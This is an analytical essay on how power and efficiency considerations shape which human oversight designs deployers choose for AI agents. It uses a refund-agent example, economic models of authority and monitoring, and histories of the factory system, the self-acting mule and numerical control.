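# How power and managerial control shape which AI oversight designs get built

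## Oversight designs and the two explanations for them

An organisation that uses an AI system has to choose an oversight design, which sets who or what checks the system, when, and how much power the checker has to change or stop what the system does. A hospital can have a radiologist correct each AI-written report before it reaches a patient, or it can have a safety officer track the error rate from month to month without checking individual reports. The choice matters more with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that work through several steps of a task by themselves and use other software to send emails, change records or move money.

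There are two broad explanations for why a deployer (the organisation that uses the system, not the vendor that builds it) picks a particular oversight design. The efficiency explanation is that the deployer picks it because it gives more or better output for its cost. The control explanation is that the deployer picks it because it keeps or shifts power over the work, even if that somewhat reduces output. Power here mostly means decision rights, the recognised authority to make a given decision, including whether to stop the system.

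Lists of oversight designs are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment to the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators now use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user, from one who directs all the work to one who only observes. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. For example, a designer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. If they are right, something other than the technology must settle the oversight design, and it could be cost, law or habit as well as power.

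### Five designs for one refund agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for uses such as refund approval, which serves as a running example here. A customer writes to an online retailer to say that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the retailer's refund policy and calls the function that sends the money back. The operator is the customer-service worker who works directly with the agent.

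In the operator-in-the-loop design, no refund goes out until the operator approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of its developer documentation, describes the process. When the agent calls a function that needs approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the function, and returns the pending request with a saved copy of the agent's progress. The same run resumes once someone approves or rejects the request, even if that takes hours. The operator decides only after the agent has concluded that a refund is due, and may have had no part in the reasoning.

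A retailer that finds the approval queue too slow can let refunds go out immediately and have the operator watch a live feed, with a button to interrupt. If the operator isn't paying attention, refunds then go through instead of waiting for approval. The money may also have left before the operator has read the entry.

In central monitoring, a separate person or unit watches many agents, and often their operators, from one place. This unit can catch patterns that no single operator would, such as forty claims for broken kettles from one address. It can also see that one operator overrides the agent twice as often as the others. The same dashboard serves both to detect fraud and to supervise staff, so its existence alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

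An automated reviewer is software that allows, blocks or escalates the agent's actions in place of a person. In OpenAI's documentation, the run pauses so that "a person or policy" can decide, so a retailer can replace the operator with software without building a new agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to let agents read data freely, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and apply stricter approval to financial transactions. It also describes standing approvals, where a reviewer accepts a type of action once and later cases pass without further review. The person who writes the rule then makes the judgement in advance, and may never meet a customer.

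Under full autonomy, no person or automated reviewer checks refunds as they happen. The retailer learns of mistakes from complaints, its accounts or a later audit. Feng and colleagues see a case for very high autonomy when human intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its errors cannot affect the outside world. Refunds affect the outside world, so only the first reason could apply.

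| Design | Who sees the agent's actions | Who can stop it | Who sets its rules | Who is likely to take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-in-the-loop | The operator, refund by refund | The operator, before money moves | Managers, within the options the vendor offers | The operator who approved |
| A person who watches and can interrupt | The operator, on a live feed | The operator, often after money has moved | Managers | The operator who failed to notice |
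| Central monitoring | The central unit, mostly as totals and alerts | The central unit; operators only if managers leave them that right | The central unit or the managers above it | The unit for a missed pattern, the operator for a single case |
| Automated reviewer | The reviewing software; people see escalated cases and logs | The software, or a person once a case escalates | Whoever writes the policy, including a vendor through default settings | The policy's author, with deployer and vendor in dispute |
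| Full autonomy | Nobody at the time | Whoever holds the off-switch, usually managers or engineers | Managers and vendor, in advance | The deployer's management |

The last column is a rough guess about blame inside the firm, and courts may see it differently. A person can be blamed for an error they had no power to prevent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". An operator who has eight seconds per refund and cannot see the order history is in that position, because they cannot properly check what they approve. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt a list of four things an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, command of their own faculties, and the motivation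 to do the job properly. In their workshops, people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often checked the answers one by one and found that ineffective and frustrating. In a workplace, a manager usually sets such time limits.

Real deployments mix oversight designs. The retailer might issue refunds under $50 without review, send those up to $500 to an automated reviewer, and have an operator review the rest. Most arguments over oversight are about where to set such thresholds and who may change them.

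### Three meanings of "efficient"

A manager who calls a design efficient may mean that it yields more output per unit of cost, more profit for the employer, or more joint surplus, which is the combined gains of employer and worker. These three often occur together, and the dispute between the two explanations is about the cases where they don't.

*The labor market and corporate structure* (Acemoglu and Newman, 2002) models one such case, in which an employer can secure effort through wages or monitoring. Effort costs the worker *e*. A worker who shirks is caught with probability *q* and then earns nothing, so the worker will work only if the wage *w* satisfies *w* − *e* ≥ (1 − *q*)*w*, or equivalently *w* ≥ *e*/*q*. More monitoring raises *q* and lets the employer pay less.

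Suppose, using made-up figures, that effort costs each of the retailer's operators the equivalent of $10 an hour. If managers catch half of all shirking, the retailer has to pay $20 an hour to deter it. If new monitoring software catches 80%, $12.50 is enough, provided the operator has no better offer elsewhere. If the software costs $4 per operator-hour, the retailer gains $3.50 an hour and the operator loses $7.50. Together they are $4 worse off, and the same number of refunds are checked as before. Acemoglu and Newman call this sort of monitoring a type of "rent-seeking", and in their model firms left to themselves spend too much on it.

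An accountant would call the same change a productivity gain, since an hour of checking now costs $16.50 instead of $20. So in the first meaning, "cost" has to mean the resources used (hours, equipment, computing), not the price the employer pays. Even then, output per unit of cost can rise while joint surplus falls. Suppose a timer on the approval screen pushes operators from 40 refunds an hour to 60 at the same wage. If the extra output is worth $4 an hour to the retailer and the extra strain costs the operator $6, output per paid hour has risen by half but joint surplus has fallen. Joint surplus also leaves out any loss to customers whose valid claims the design refuses.

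Automation can raise profit while wasting resources. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and could produce $20 worth of output in another job, and software can do the clerk's work for $25. The employer saves $5 by automating, but the economy spends $25 to free labour worth $20. They estimate from US data for 1980 to 2016 that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3%, but that targeting these jobs cancelled 60–90% of the gain. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an MIT news report, quotes Acemoglu as saying "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity" and gives call-centre technology as an example.

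This is good evidence that profit and productivity can diverge on a large scale. It is weaker evidence for the control explanation, because the firms in the model only minimise cost, and the estimate covers automating tasks rather than overseeing machines.

It also suggests why the control explanation is so hard to test. If closer control lowers wages, a retailer that cares only about profit will choose the controlling design. A researcher can observe the choice, the profit and the manager's honest reason ("it saves money") and still not know which explanation holds. The economist Stephen Marglin's version of the control explanation, in *Knowledge and Power* (1984), avoids part of this problem. It distinguishes the advantages that control gives capitalists from efficiency gains that the whole population shares, which at least separates profit from the wider surplus. Drago (1986), reviewing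 neo-Marxist claims that capitalist firms are inefficient, was more pessimistic. Drago distinguished technical inefficiency, where the same inputs could yield more, from Pareto inefficiency, where some change could help one party without hurting anyone, and argued that no one can validate claims of technical inefficiency. That conclusion seems too sweeping for software, because a retailer can run two approval designs side by side for a month on the same agent, though it would still be difficult to measure how hard the operators worked in each.

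### Labour process theory

Labour process theory, a line of research that starts from Marx, gives the fullest statement of the control explanation. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces its development for researchers in human-computer interaction. In this theory, an employer buys a worker's capacity to work for a period, but the purchase doesn't fix how much work gets done, and managerial control exists to turn that capacity into work.

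Harry Braverman revived the theory in the 1970s by arguing that modern management separates planning from execution, whereas a craft worker did both. In his account, managers keep the planning, design and coordination, and workers carry out narrow steps that need little training, which makes them cheaper and easier to replace. In the refund case, an experienced clerk once judged whether a customer's story was plausible and knew which supplier packed its kettles badly. Now head office writes the policy, the agent applies it and the operator clicks. Braverman would count this as a loss to the worker even if the refund decisions got better.

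Andrew Friedman distinguished two strategies that managers use. Direct control relies on close supervision and leaves workers little discretion; in Friedman's words, quoted by Qin and Cheon, it "treats workers as though they were machines". Responsible autonomy gives workers some leeway so that they will use their initiative for the firm's benefit. A retailer uses direct control if it scripts every approval, and responsible autonomy if it lets operators override the agent within a monthly budget. Richard Edwards added technical control, in which managers build direction into the machinery and the flow of work, as on an assembly line. An approval queue can direct operators in the same way, by assigning the next case, timing the answer and flagging anyone who falls behind, without a supervisor present.

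Critics objected that Braverman had left out resistance and treated workers as passive. Qin and Cheon, for example, cite London bus drivers who chose not to switch on the performance monitors fitted to their buses. Friedman held that resistance was one reason managers turned to responsible autonomy. On that view, the theory would predict that an oversight design results from a struggle between managers and workers and may not match either side's plan.

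But if the theory counts both tight supervision and generous discretion as control, it fits every design a retailer could choose. It can be tested only if its users say beforehand which conditions should produce which strategy. Friedman and Edwards both trace control to the pursuit of profit rather than a taste for domination, so their version falls where the two explanations overlap. Qin and Cheon advocate the theory, and their review interprets cases through it without comparing that interpretation with an efficiency account.

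### Four tests

Four questions can help to pull the explanations apart. Each has a known weakness.

1. Did the deployer reject a more productive design? Suppose a trial shows that operators who can edit the agent's instructions halve the number of wrong refunds at no extra cost, and the retailer still keeps the instructions at head office. That would be the most direct evidence for control. The weakness is hidden costs, such as fraud by staff, that the trial did not pick up.

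2. Does the design differ where power differs and the technology is the same? Two retailers might buy the same agent, one of them with a union or works council. Acemoglu and Newman compared six rich countries and found more managers per worker in the United States and Canada than in Japan, Spain, Italy and Norway, although all could plausibly use the same technology. They caution that countries define "manager" differently. Their own explanation also runs through wages: where unions or regulation push pay up, firms need less monitoring. Power then shapes the design without any manager having sought control for its own sake.

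3. Does the design change when performance changes and power does not? OpenAI's guide advises human oversight of large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". If deployers follow that advice, approvals should fall away as errors do, and the efficiency explanation gains. Feng and colleagues propose a way to find how much oversight performance requires: run the agent alone, then add user involvement step by step until it reaches a set accuracy. A deployer that keeps far more or far less than that needs another reason. The difficulty is that a better agent also makes the operator easier to replace, so power rarely stands still.

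4. Do the deciders' private reasons match their public ones? Minutes and internal memos can show managers discussing discipline while the press release is about quality. Qin and Cheon report the observation of another labour process theorist, Thompson, that control is rarely the stated purpose of new technology and often its unstated justification. That makes a candid memo valuable. It also makes silence in the files hard to read, and tempts a believer to treat missing evidence as confirmation.

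### Rival explanations

Some designs may have little to do with either explanation and instead reflect liability or safety rules. A retailer may keep an operator in charge of large refunds because its lawyers want a named person responsible for each payment. If so, the design should depend more on the size of possible claims than on the agent's error rate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems. A design adopted to comply with such a rule should differ between places with and without the rule, or change when the rule takes effect.

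Engineers' enthusiasm has the opposite effect, encouraging more autonomy than cost or control would favour. Feng and colleagues suspect that research still focuses on automating tasks partly because the standard benchmarks score agents on finishing tasks by themselves. OpenAI's guide calls it "tempting" to build a fully autonomous agent at once but reports that customers usually do better step by step. Public funding can matter too, since a state that pays for a technology may want things from it that no private buyer would. The US Air Force, for example, paid for much of the early work on numerical control, in which machine tools run from coded instructions prepared away from the machine.

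Inherited systems are a rival explanation, and possibly the most common one. Many firms run old software that other programs can't connect to directly, and OpenAI's guide suggests that agents operate such systems through the screen, as a person would. If the retailer's refund program already required a supervisor's password for refunds above $200, the new agent will stop there too. A researcher who finds a human check at $200 would then have to ask who added the password requirement and why.

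## What economic models say about who gets to decide

Economists argued about control and efficiency in factories long before they argued about software. In eighteenth-century Britain, much textile work ran on the putting-out system, in which merchants gave families wool or cotton to spin or weave at home and paid them for what they returned. The merchants owned the product but had little say over when people worked or how hard. In *What Do Bosses Do?*, Marglin (1974) argued that owners built factories to take over those decisions, and that factories succeeded without first being more productive.

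Marglin's *The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production* argues that supervision in the factory "could and did reduce costs without being technologically superior". The usual argument is that the factory survived competition, so it must have been cheaper and therefore technically better. Marglin accepted that it was cheaper but denied that this made it better. Suppose a weaver at home works 40 hours a week and makes 40 yards of cloth. In the owner's shed, the same weaver works 60 hours on the same loom, makes 60 yards, and earns a quarter more. Labour cost per yard falls by a sixth, although the weaving technology has not improved.

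Marglin's best evidence is factories that had no new machines. Benjamin Gott, a large Yorkshire wool manufacturer, had spinning and weaving done by hand in his factory for a quarter of a century and seems to have made a satisfactory profit. Some cotton masters gathered 150 or 200 handlooms under one roof, and Marglin found no sign that these looms differed from those in cottages. But a historian Marglin quotes says such sheds were never the main way of organising cotton weaving. We also can't tell where a shed's profit came from just by knowing that it was profitable.

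The historian David Landes replied in 1986, and *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) weighs the two accounts. Landes granted that owners wanted control over the work, but argued that this was not enough, because cottage production was cheap and only power-driven machines could beat it. He also argued that dividing labour saves money, because a master who splits a job into steps can pay for skilled workers only on the steps that need them. The economist Oliver Williamson took a third position, that factories saved on quality control, transport and stocks of material. These savings would explain Gott's profits without better machines or any loss to the workers.

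To make his case, Marglin would need to show that factory workers produced no more than cottage workers using the same tools with the same effort, and that their pay did not make up for the extra hours and lost freedom. Weavers in handloom sheds used the same tools as cottage weavers, but this evidence lacks figures on effort and pay. Landes would need to show that factories produced more than cottages for the same effort, or that the new machines could not have worked on a cottage scale.

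Berg offers some evidence against Landes on that last point. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, the water frame, is the standard example of a machine that required a mill, but the version he patented in 1769 was small and turned by a handle. A replica in London's Science Museum spins well. Arkwright and his partners licensed the machine only in units of a thousand spindles, which made it economic only with water power. Berg quotes one explanation, that they feared people would copy a small machine at home. This is a guess about their motive, and it concerns a vendor's control over copying, not an employer's control over workers. Still, a machine's scale can reflect a business decision that later observers mistake for a technical necessity.

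Berg also recalls the economist Paul Samuelson's challenge that in a perfectly competitive market it makes no difference who hires whom, so workers who disliked the boss could have hired the equipment and worked for themselves. Marglin replied that the market was not competitive, because a few merchants in each district dominated the trade in half-finished goods. Berg adds that many outworkers were in debt to their merchant, so they could not easily sell to anyone else. Whether an inefficient form of control can survive therefore depends on what the weaker party can borrow, sell or bargain for, and formal models make those conditions explicit.

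### A model of authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A person with formal authority can lose real authority to someone who knows more. A boss who has not looked into a proposal does best to accept it, provided the subordinate's interests are not too different from the boss's. In the refund example, when an operator approves a refund without opening the order, the agent has real authority even though the operator has formal authority.

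*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by giving the employer an AI that investigates the options. The employer decides whether the worker or the AI has the final say. Suppose a customer tells a retailer that a kettle is broken. The possible responses include a refund, a replacement, a voucher and a request for photographs. The employer prefers a replacement, while the worker prefers a full refund because it ends the conversation. Some options are bad enough that neither side would choose without knowing which option was which, and doing nothing is worth zero to both.

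The model uses these quantities:

- *B* is the employer's gain when the employer's preferred option goes ahead, and *b* is the worker's gain from the worker's preferred option.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of *B* that the employer still gets from the worker's preferred option. An α near 1 means that the employer loses little by letting the worker choose.
- β (beta) is the fraction of *b* that the worker still gets from the employer's preferred option.
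- *E* is the chance that the AI finds out what the options are worth. If it does, it picks the employer's favourite.
- *e* is the worker's effort, measured as the chance that the worker finds out what the options are worth. It costs the worker *g*(*e*), which rises faster and faster as *e* grows.

The employer first gives either the worker or the AI the authority to decide, and the worker then chooses how hard to investigate. The one without authority reports what it has found, and the other decides.

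If the worker has authority, the payoffs are:

Employer: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

Worker: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*)

An informed worker picks the worker's favourite. An uninformed one accepts the AI's suggestion, if there is one. If the AI has authority, the order is reversed:

Employer: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Worker: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

The worker keeps investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. With *g*′(*e*) for the cost of that extra effort, the conditions are:

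Worker has authority: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b*

AI has authority: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*

When the AI has authority, the worker's findings count only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. When the worker has authority, they also count if the AI has found something, because the worker can replace the AI's choice with one the worker prefers. This adds *E*(1 − β)*b* to the worker's incentive to investigate. The addition is zero if β is 1, because the worker then always likes the AI's choice and has no reason to override it. A better AI lowers the worker's effort under both arrangements, because the worker can more often leave the job to it. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

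Giving the AI authority therefore gets the employer its favourite option whenever the AI succeeds, but the worker puts in less effort than they would with authority of their own, and that effort matters when the AI fails.

### A worked example

Suppose *B* and *b* both equal 1, β is 0.6, and effort costs *e*²/2. Effort is then 1 − 0.6*E* when the worker decides and 1 − *E* when the AI does. The figures that follow are newly calculated from the payoff equations; Athey and colleagues do not report them. Their simplified condition for this cost function, 1 ≥ αβ, does not appear to follow from the payoffs. It would hold for every permitted α and β, so it would always favour AI authority.

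Suppose first that α is 0.8, so the employer and the worker mostly want the same things. If the AI succeeds half the time, the employer gets 0.71 when the worker decides and 0.70 when the AI does. The two arrangements are equally good for the employer when *E* reaches 0.6, and above that the employer prefers AI authority. This retailer behaves as the efficiency explanation predicts, because its preference changes with the AI's performance while everyone's power stays the same.

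Now lower α to 0.6, so the employer gets less from the worker's preferred option, and keep *E* at 0.5:

| | Worker decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's effort (*e*) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Employer's payoff | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Worker's payoff | 0.545 | 0.425 |
| Joint surplus | 1.115 | 1.075 |
| Chance that nobody finds a good option | 15% | 25% |

The employer prefers AI authority even though joint surplus is lower and more customers get no proper answer. It accepts more failures because it gets its own way more often when the AI succeeds. With α at 0.6, the employer prefers AI authority to worker authority at any value of *E* above zero. If a researcher found that this retailer's design did not respond to the AI's error rate, profit alone would explain it, though the researcher might suspect a wish for control.

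The result depends on wages being fixed. The worker would gain 0.12 from having authority, while the employer would lose only 0.08. If the worker could take a pay cut worth 0.10 in exchange for the final say, the employer would get 0.67 and the worker 0.445, both more than under AI authority. Aghion and Tirole argue that handing over decisions can let an employer pay less, and that employers should give up decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the worker. The inefficient design survives only if something blocks the bargain, which could be a minimum wage or the worker's doubt that the employer would keep its promise. When operators are spread over several sites and have no union, there may also be nobody to make the offer.

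The example also assumes that the employer already uses the AI. With α at 0.8, an employer who could leave it out would do so until *E* reached 0.75, because the worker alone yields 0.80. This is partly a result of the cost function, *e*²/2, under which a worker without an AI always finds the answer, as no real operator does. Athey and colleagues' general assumptions rule this out by making certainty prohibitively costly, but the cost function in their examples doesn't meet that condition. The comparisons between arrangements are therefore more informative than the exact thresholds.

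The model also makes the strong assumption that everyone knows *E*. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time but a vendor's sales material convinces workers that it succeeds 90% of the time. With α at 0.8 and the worker in charge, effort falls from 0.70 to 0.46 and the employer's payoff falls from 0.71 to about 0.64. The worker still has formal authority but approves the AI's suggestions without looking more often. The vendor has no payoff in the model, so the model can't explain designs that vendors prefer for their own reasons.

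Real designs also fall between the two arrangements. In one, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, a subordinate acts without approval and the boss can reverse the action later at a cost. The boss then steps in only when the stakes exceed that cost. For example, a retailer might issue refunds without prior approval and recover only the large mistaken ones. The subordinate has more initiative than under prior approval, but some bad decisions stand because they are too small to be worth reversing.

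### AI made worse on purpose

If a better AI makes workers less careful, an employer might not want the best AI it can get. Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who has authority and by whether the employer wants the AI to improve:

- *Replacement AI* has authority, and the employer wants it as good as possible. This suits a very reliable AI and leads towards full autonomy.
- *Augmentation AI* advises a worker who has authority, and the employer again wants it to improve. It suits a weaker AI and a worker whose interests are close to the employer's and whose effort falls only slightly as the AI gets better.
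- *Unreliable AI* has authority, but the employer keeps it less reliable than it could be, so that workers stay alert for the cases it misses.
- *Antagonistic AI* advises a worker who has authority, and the employer biases it towards options the worker dislikes. The worker then investigates more in order to avoid having to accept its suggestion.

A retailer could build an antagonistic refund agent that suggests, whenever it is allowed to, that the operator phone the customer and argue. Operators who hate those calls would read the order history to find a reason for a different answer. An engineer who measured only the AI's accuracy would see this design as irrational.

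The model's results on deliberately bad AI are less robust than the rest. In the worked example, the employer does best with either the most capable AI available or none, and neither kind of deliberately bad AI beats having no AI. A deliberately mediocre AI can be the best choice under other cost functions, but the employer would have to know how workers' effort responds to the AI's quality. Athey and colleagues offer no case of a firm that deliberately chose a worse AI. Their argument does give an efficiency reason for design choices such as hiding the AI's suggestion until the operator has entered a decision, which an observer might otherwise take for a way to test or discipline staff.

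### When monitoring raises effort

Interference from above reduces workers' effort in Aghion and Tirole's authority model, while monitoring increases it in Acemoglu and Newman's wage model. Aghion and Tirole explain that a monitoring model assumes both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as theft or idleness, so closer checking improves behaviour. In their own model, workers have to find out what the right action is, and they have less reason to do so if the boss is likely to overrule them.

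An operator's job can include both kinds of work. A dashboard that counts clicks may get operators to answer more cases an hour while giving them less reason to check whether the agent has misread a warranty. Oversight would then get worse even as measured effort rose, and a trial that recorded only cases per hour would make the dashboard look like an improvement.

In *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, Skott and Guy (2007) ask what happens to pay when technology makes monitoring easier. In their example, trucking employers before the 1980s had only a vague idea of where a truck was. Satellite tracking later showed them its location and often how the engine was running. Drivers needed the same skills as before but had less room to use slack in the schedule. They call such a change power-biased, in contrast to the more common idea that technology raises inequality by rewarding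 skill. They admit that pure cases like this are exceptional.

In Skott and Guy's model, as in Acemoglu and Newman's, workers put in effort to keep a well-paid job, and firms that monitor better get more work for the same wage. With the cost of effort used in Skott and Guy's simulations, firms always pay 25% more than the worker's fallback, which is what the worker could expect after losing the job. Wages then change only when the fallback does, and the fallback depends on wages and unemployment elsewhere.

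Skott and Guy simulate an economy with two groups of workers and let firms monitor only one of them more closely. The results depend on how easily firms can substitute one group's work for the other's. The table shows the change as the monitoring parameter rises from 0.1 to 1:

| Ease of substitution | Monitored group's effort | Monitored group's wage | Monitored group's unemployment | Other group's wage |
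|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (elasticity 1) | 0.45 to 0.72 | 4.45 to 5.73 | 21% to 18% | 4.45 to 5.90 |
| Low (elasticity 0.5) | 0.45 to 0.69 | 4.45 to 4.63 | 21% to 19% | 4.45 to 6.73 |
| Very low (elasticity about 0.09) | 0.45 to 0.61 | 4.45 to 2.55 | 21% to 25% | 4.45 to 8.11 |

Pay per unit of effort falls in every row. In the first row, the monitored workers still end up better off, even after allowing for the harder work, because firms want more of their labour once it costs less to manage. In the last row, they work harder for much less money. Firms there can't do much with the extra effort without more work from the other group, so the value of that effort falls sharply.

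A loss of workplace power can leave workers richer, which is a problem for any simple version of the control explanation. A fall in workers' power doesn't by itself prove that the employer gained at their expense. Skott and Guy think low substitution is the realistic case, but they base this on estimates for groups that differ in skill, because they knew of none for groups that differ in power. Their figures come from simulations rather than measurements. They also take the new monitoring technology as given, so their model covers the effects of monitoring but not why a particular firm adopts it.

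### Automating jobs that pay above the market rate

An employer who pays more than the market rate to secure effort can monitor the worker more closely or remove the worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo study removal, which can save the employer money while wasting resources. Economists call the excess pay a rent. It may come from union bargaining, licensing rules, custom or the need to motivate effort. It does not include higher pay for rare skills or unpleasant conditions.

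If firms target jobs that pay rents, automation should remove well-paid jobs more often than badly paid ones among similar workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo find this pattern in their US data, where wage losses within groups exposed to automation were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles. They also measured rents more directly, using pay differences between industries and occupations, the wages people lost after displacement, and how often workers quit. Quit rates are especially useful because they help distinguish rents from skill that the data miss. A high wage might reflect either, but a worker whose skill would earn the same pay elsewhere would have no special reason to stay.

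They estimate that the jobs lost to automation had paid, on average, about 35% more than the workers' opportunity cost. They attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for the exposed groups' labour and 10 from the loss of rents. The net productivity gain from 1980 to 2016 was only 0.3–1.3% after subtracting the loss from targeting high-rent jobs.

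The inefficient automation in their model does not happen if workers and firms bargain over employment as well as wages and reach a deal that neither could improve without hurting the other. The pay cut in the worked example avoids the problem in the same way. Both the inefficient automation and the result in the worked example arise only when workers have enough power to earn more than the market rate, or to have interests of their own, but can't bargain over the technology itself. A works council with a say over software could therefore change the design without changing anyone's preferences.

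Monitoring and automation can also substitute for each other. In the earlier refund example, an operator whom managers could only half monitor cost the retailer $20 an hour, and closer monitoring cut this to $16.50, including the software. Suppose an agent could do the operator's checking unaided for $18 an hour. The retailer would replace the half-monitored operator but keep the closely monitored one. The operator's effort costs only $10 an hour, so if the operator has no better use for the time, keeping the half-monitored operator at $20 uses the fewest resources, but an employer that minimises its own costs has no reason to do this. Outsiders would see a move from loose supervision to full autonomy as confidence in the agent, even though the retailer made it to avoid paying the operator's wage.

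### What the models can establish

The models provide an answer to Samuelson's challenge. A firm can rationally choose a design that lowers joint surplus if workers can't pay it to choose differently or if wages are above the market rate, even when its managers don't enjoy giving orders. Marglin's claim that control can be profitable without raising productivity is therefore coherent, and the models also specify when the claim should fail.

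These models can't establish that any particular firm acted on that motive. The earlier retailer, with α at 0.8 and an AI that succeeds half the time, does slightly better with the operator in charge, by 0.71 to 0.70. If its managers place a value of even 0.02 on keeping control of decisions, they will give the AI authority anyway and accept the loss. But a retailer whose managers have no such preference would make the same choice if α were 0.77, because it would then do better with AI authority. An outsider sees the same design in both firms and can't observe α to two decimal places.

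Changing the AI's performance may not help tell the two firms apart either. As *E* rises, both keep the AI in charge. If the AI became much worse, the profit-seeking firm might return authority to the operator sooner, but its managers could also decide that operators had lost the habit of checking and leave the AI in charge. Experiments can try to measure a taste for control directly by having people pay to keep the right to make a decision. To study an actual firm, researchers have to rely on its trials and internal records.

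## Two archival histories: the spinning mule and numerical control

Historians can sometimes learn from letters and company records what people hoped to gain from a machine. The machine's effect on the balance of power at work can differ from those hopes, as it did in the nineteenth-century cotton industry.

A spinning mule drew out and twisted cotton on hundreds of spindles at once. Early versions needed a skilled spinner, who hired and paid the assistants and could stop production by striking. The Manchester engineer Richard Roberts built a self-acting mule in the 1820s, after mill owners asked for a machine that would make them less dependent on spinners. Andrew Ure, a champion of the factory system, praised it in 1835 as a way to discipline spinners. But the economic historian William Lazonick found that British minders, the men who ran the new mules, kept much of the spinners' authority.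 They still recruited, supervised and paid their assistants, and their unions bargained over piece rates. The arrangement also suited many employers, who did not have to appoint separate supervisors for the assistants.

Ure's book is evidence of the mule's purpose, so a historian who had read only Ure, and not Lazonick's research on the result, would count the mule as a victory for managerial control. Inferring a result from a purpose is also risky in the best-known case for the control explanation, the automation of American machine tools after 1945.

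### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Until the 1940s, machinists usually guided them by hand, using cranks and levers while reading a blueprint. A factory that made millions of identical parts could build a special automatic machine for each type of part, but most machine tools made small batches of many different parts, so an automatic version had to switch easily between them. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) splits the problem of automating these tools in two. The machine needed controls that followed instructions stored on a tape, which engineers could adapt from wartime gun controls. Someone also had to put the instructions on the tape, which was the new and harder problem.

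Record-playback solves it by recording a machinist at work. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated such a system in 1947. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, describes how it worked. The machinist made the first part in the ordinary way, or moved a tracing point over a pattern. Small generators turned the machine's movements into electrical signals, which a recorder stored on magnetic tape. When the tape ran again, motors repeated the movements and cut the same part to within a thousandth of an inch. The tape held everything the machinist had done, including small adjustments made without thinking.

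With numerical control, a programmer works out the path of the cutting tool from the blueprint and codes each step as numbers on a punched tape, so nobody has to cut a first part by hand. The programmer has to foresee every movement, and may discover a mistake only when someone tries the tape on the machine. Noble compares this to the Jacquard loom, for which someone translated a drawn pattern into punched cards. Record-playback was closer to the player pianos that reproduced a particular pianist's performance.

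Both designs reduced the need for skilled machinists. Holmes's manager, Harry Palmer, called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and its promoters expected unskilled operators to load and unload the machine once a tape existed. But a factory using record-playback would still need a skilled machinist for every new part and every design change, so machinists and their unions would have had a good claim to the job of making tapes.

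Numerically controlled machines could also be programmed on the shop floor instead of in an office. In the late 1950s F. P. Caruthers, an engineer on Long Island, designed a version called Specialmatic. The operator assembled a program at the machine from ready-punched metal keys, set the speeds with dials, and could change both while cutting a trial part. How to store the instructions was therefore a separate choice from who would have the right to write and change them.

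### From wing panels to a universal machine

The design that prevailed began with John Parsons, whose company in Traverse City, Michigan, made helicopter rotor blades. To check the blades, the company needed metal templates with an exact curve. The usual method was to calculate 17 points along a two-foot curve, draw a line through them and file the metal to the line. Errors of a fiftieth of an inch were not unusual.

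Parsons's chief engineer, Frank Stulen, used an IBM punched-card calculator to work out 200 points instead. A machine operator read the positions from a list and drilled a hole at each, leaving ridges half a thousandth of an inch high for someone to file away. The permitted error fell from nine thousandths of an inch to one thousandth. Stulen said the drilling now took little skill, so the company could hire cheaper operators. Parsons wanted to go further and have punched cards move the drill, which would eliminate both the operator and the operator's mistakes. The later dispute between Parsons and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was therefore about cost and complexity, and neither side was defending the machinist's craft.

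In June 1949 the Air Force gave Parsons a $200,000 contract for an automatic machine to cut wing panels. Parsons planned a point-to-point machine. It would set the cutter at a calculated position and depth, make a straight cut, then move over about a quarter of an inch and cut again. Workers would file down the ridges. For help with the controls, Parsons hired MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, which had designed gun controls during the war.

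The laboratory's engineers wanted a machine that could cut any shape they could describe mathematically. In their continuous-path system, the cutter would move along three axes at once, in steps of half a thousandth of an inch. Parsons's method needed 40 positions across ten inches of metal, while MIT's needed 20,000 steps.

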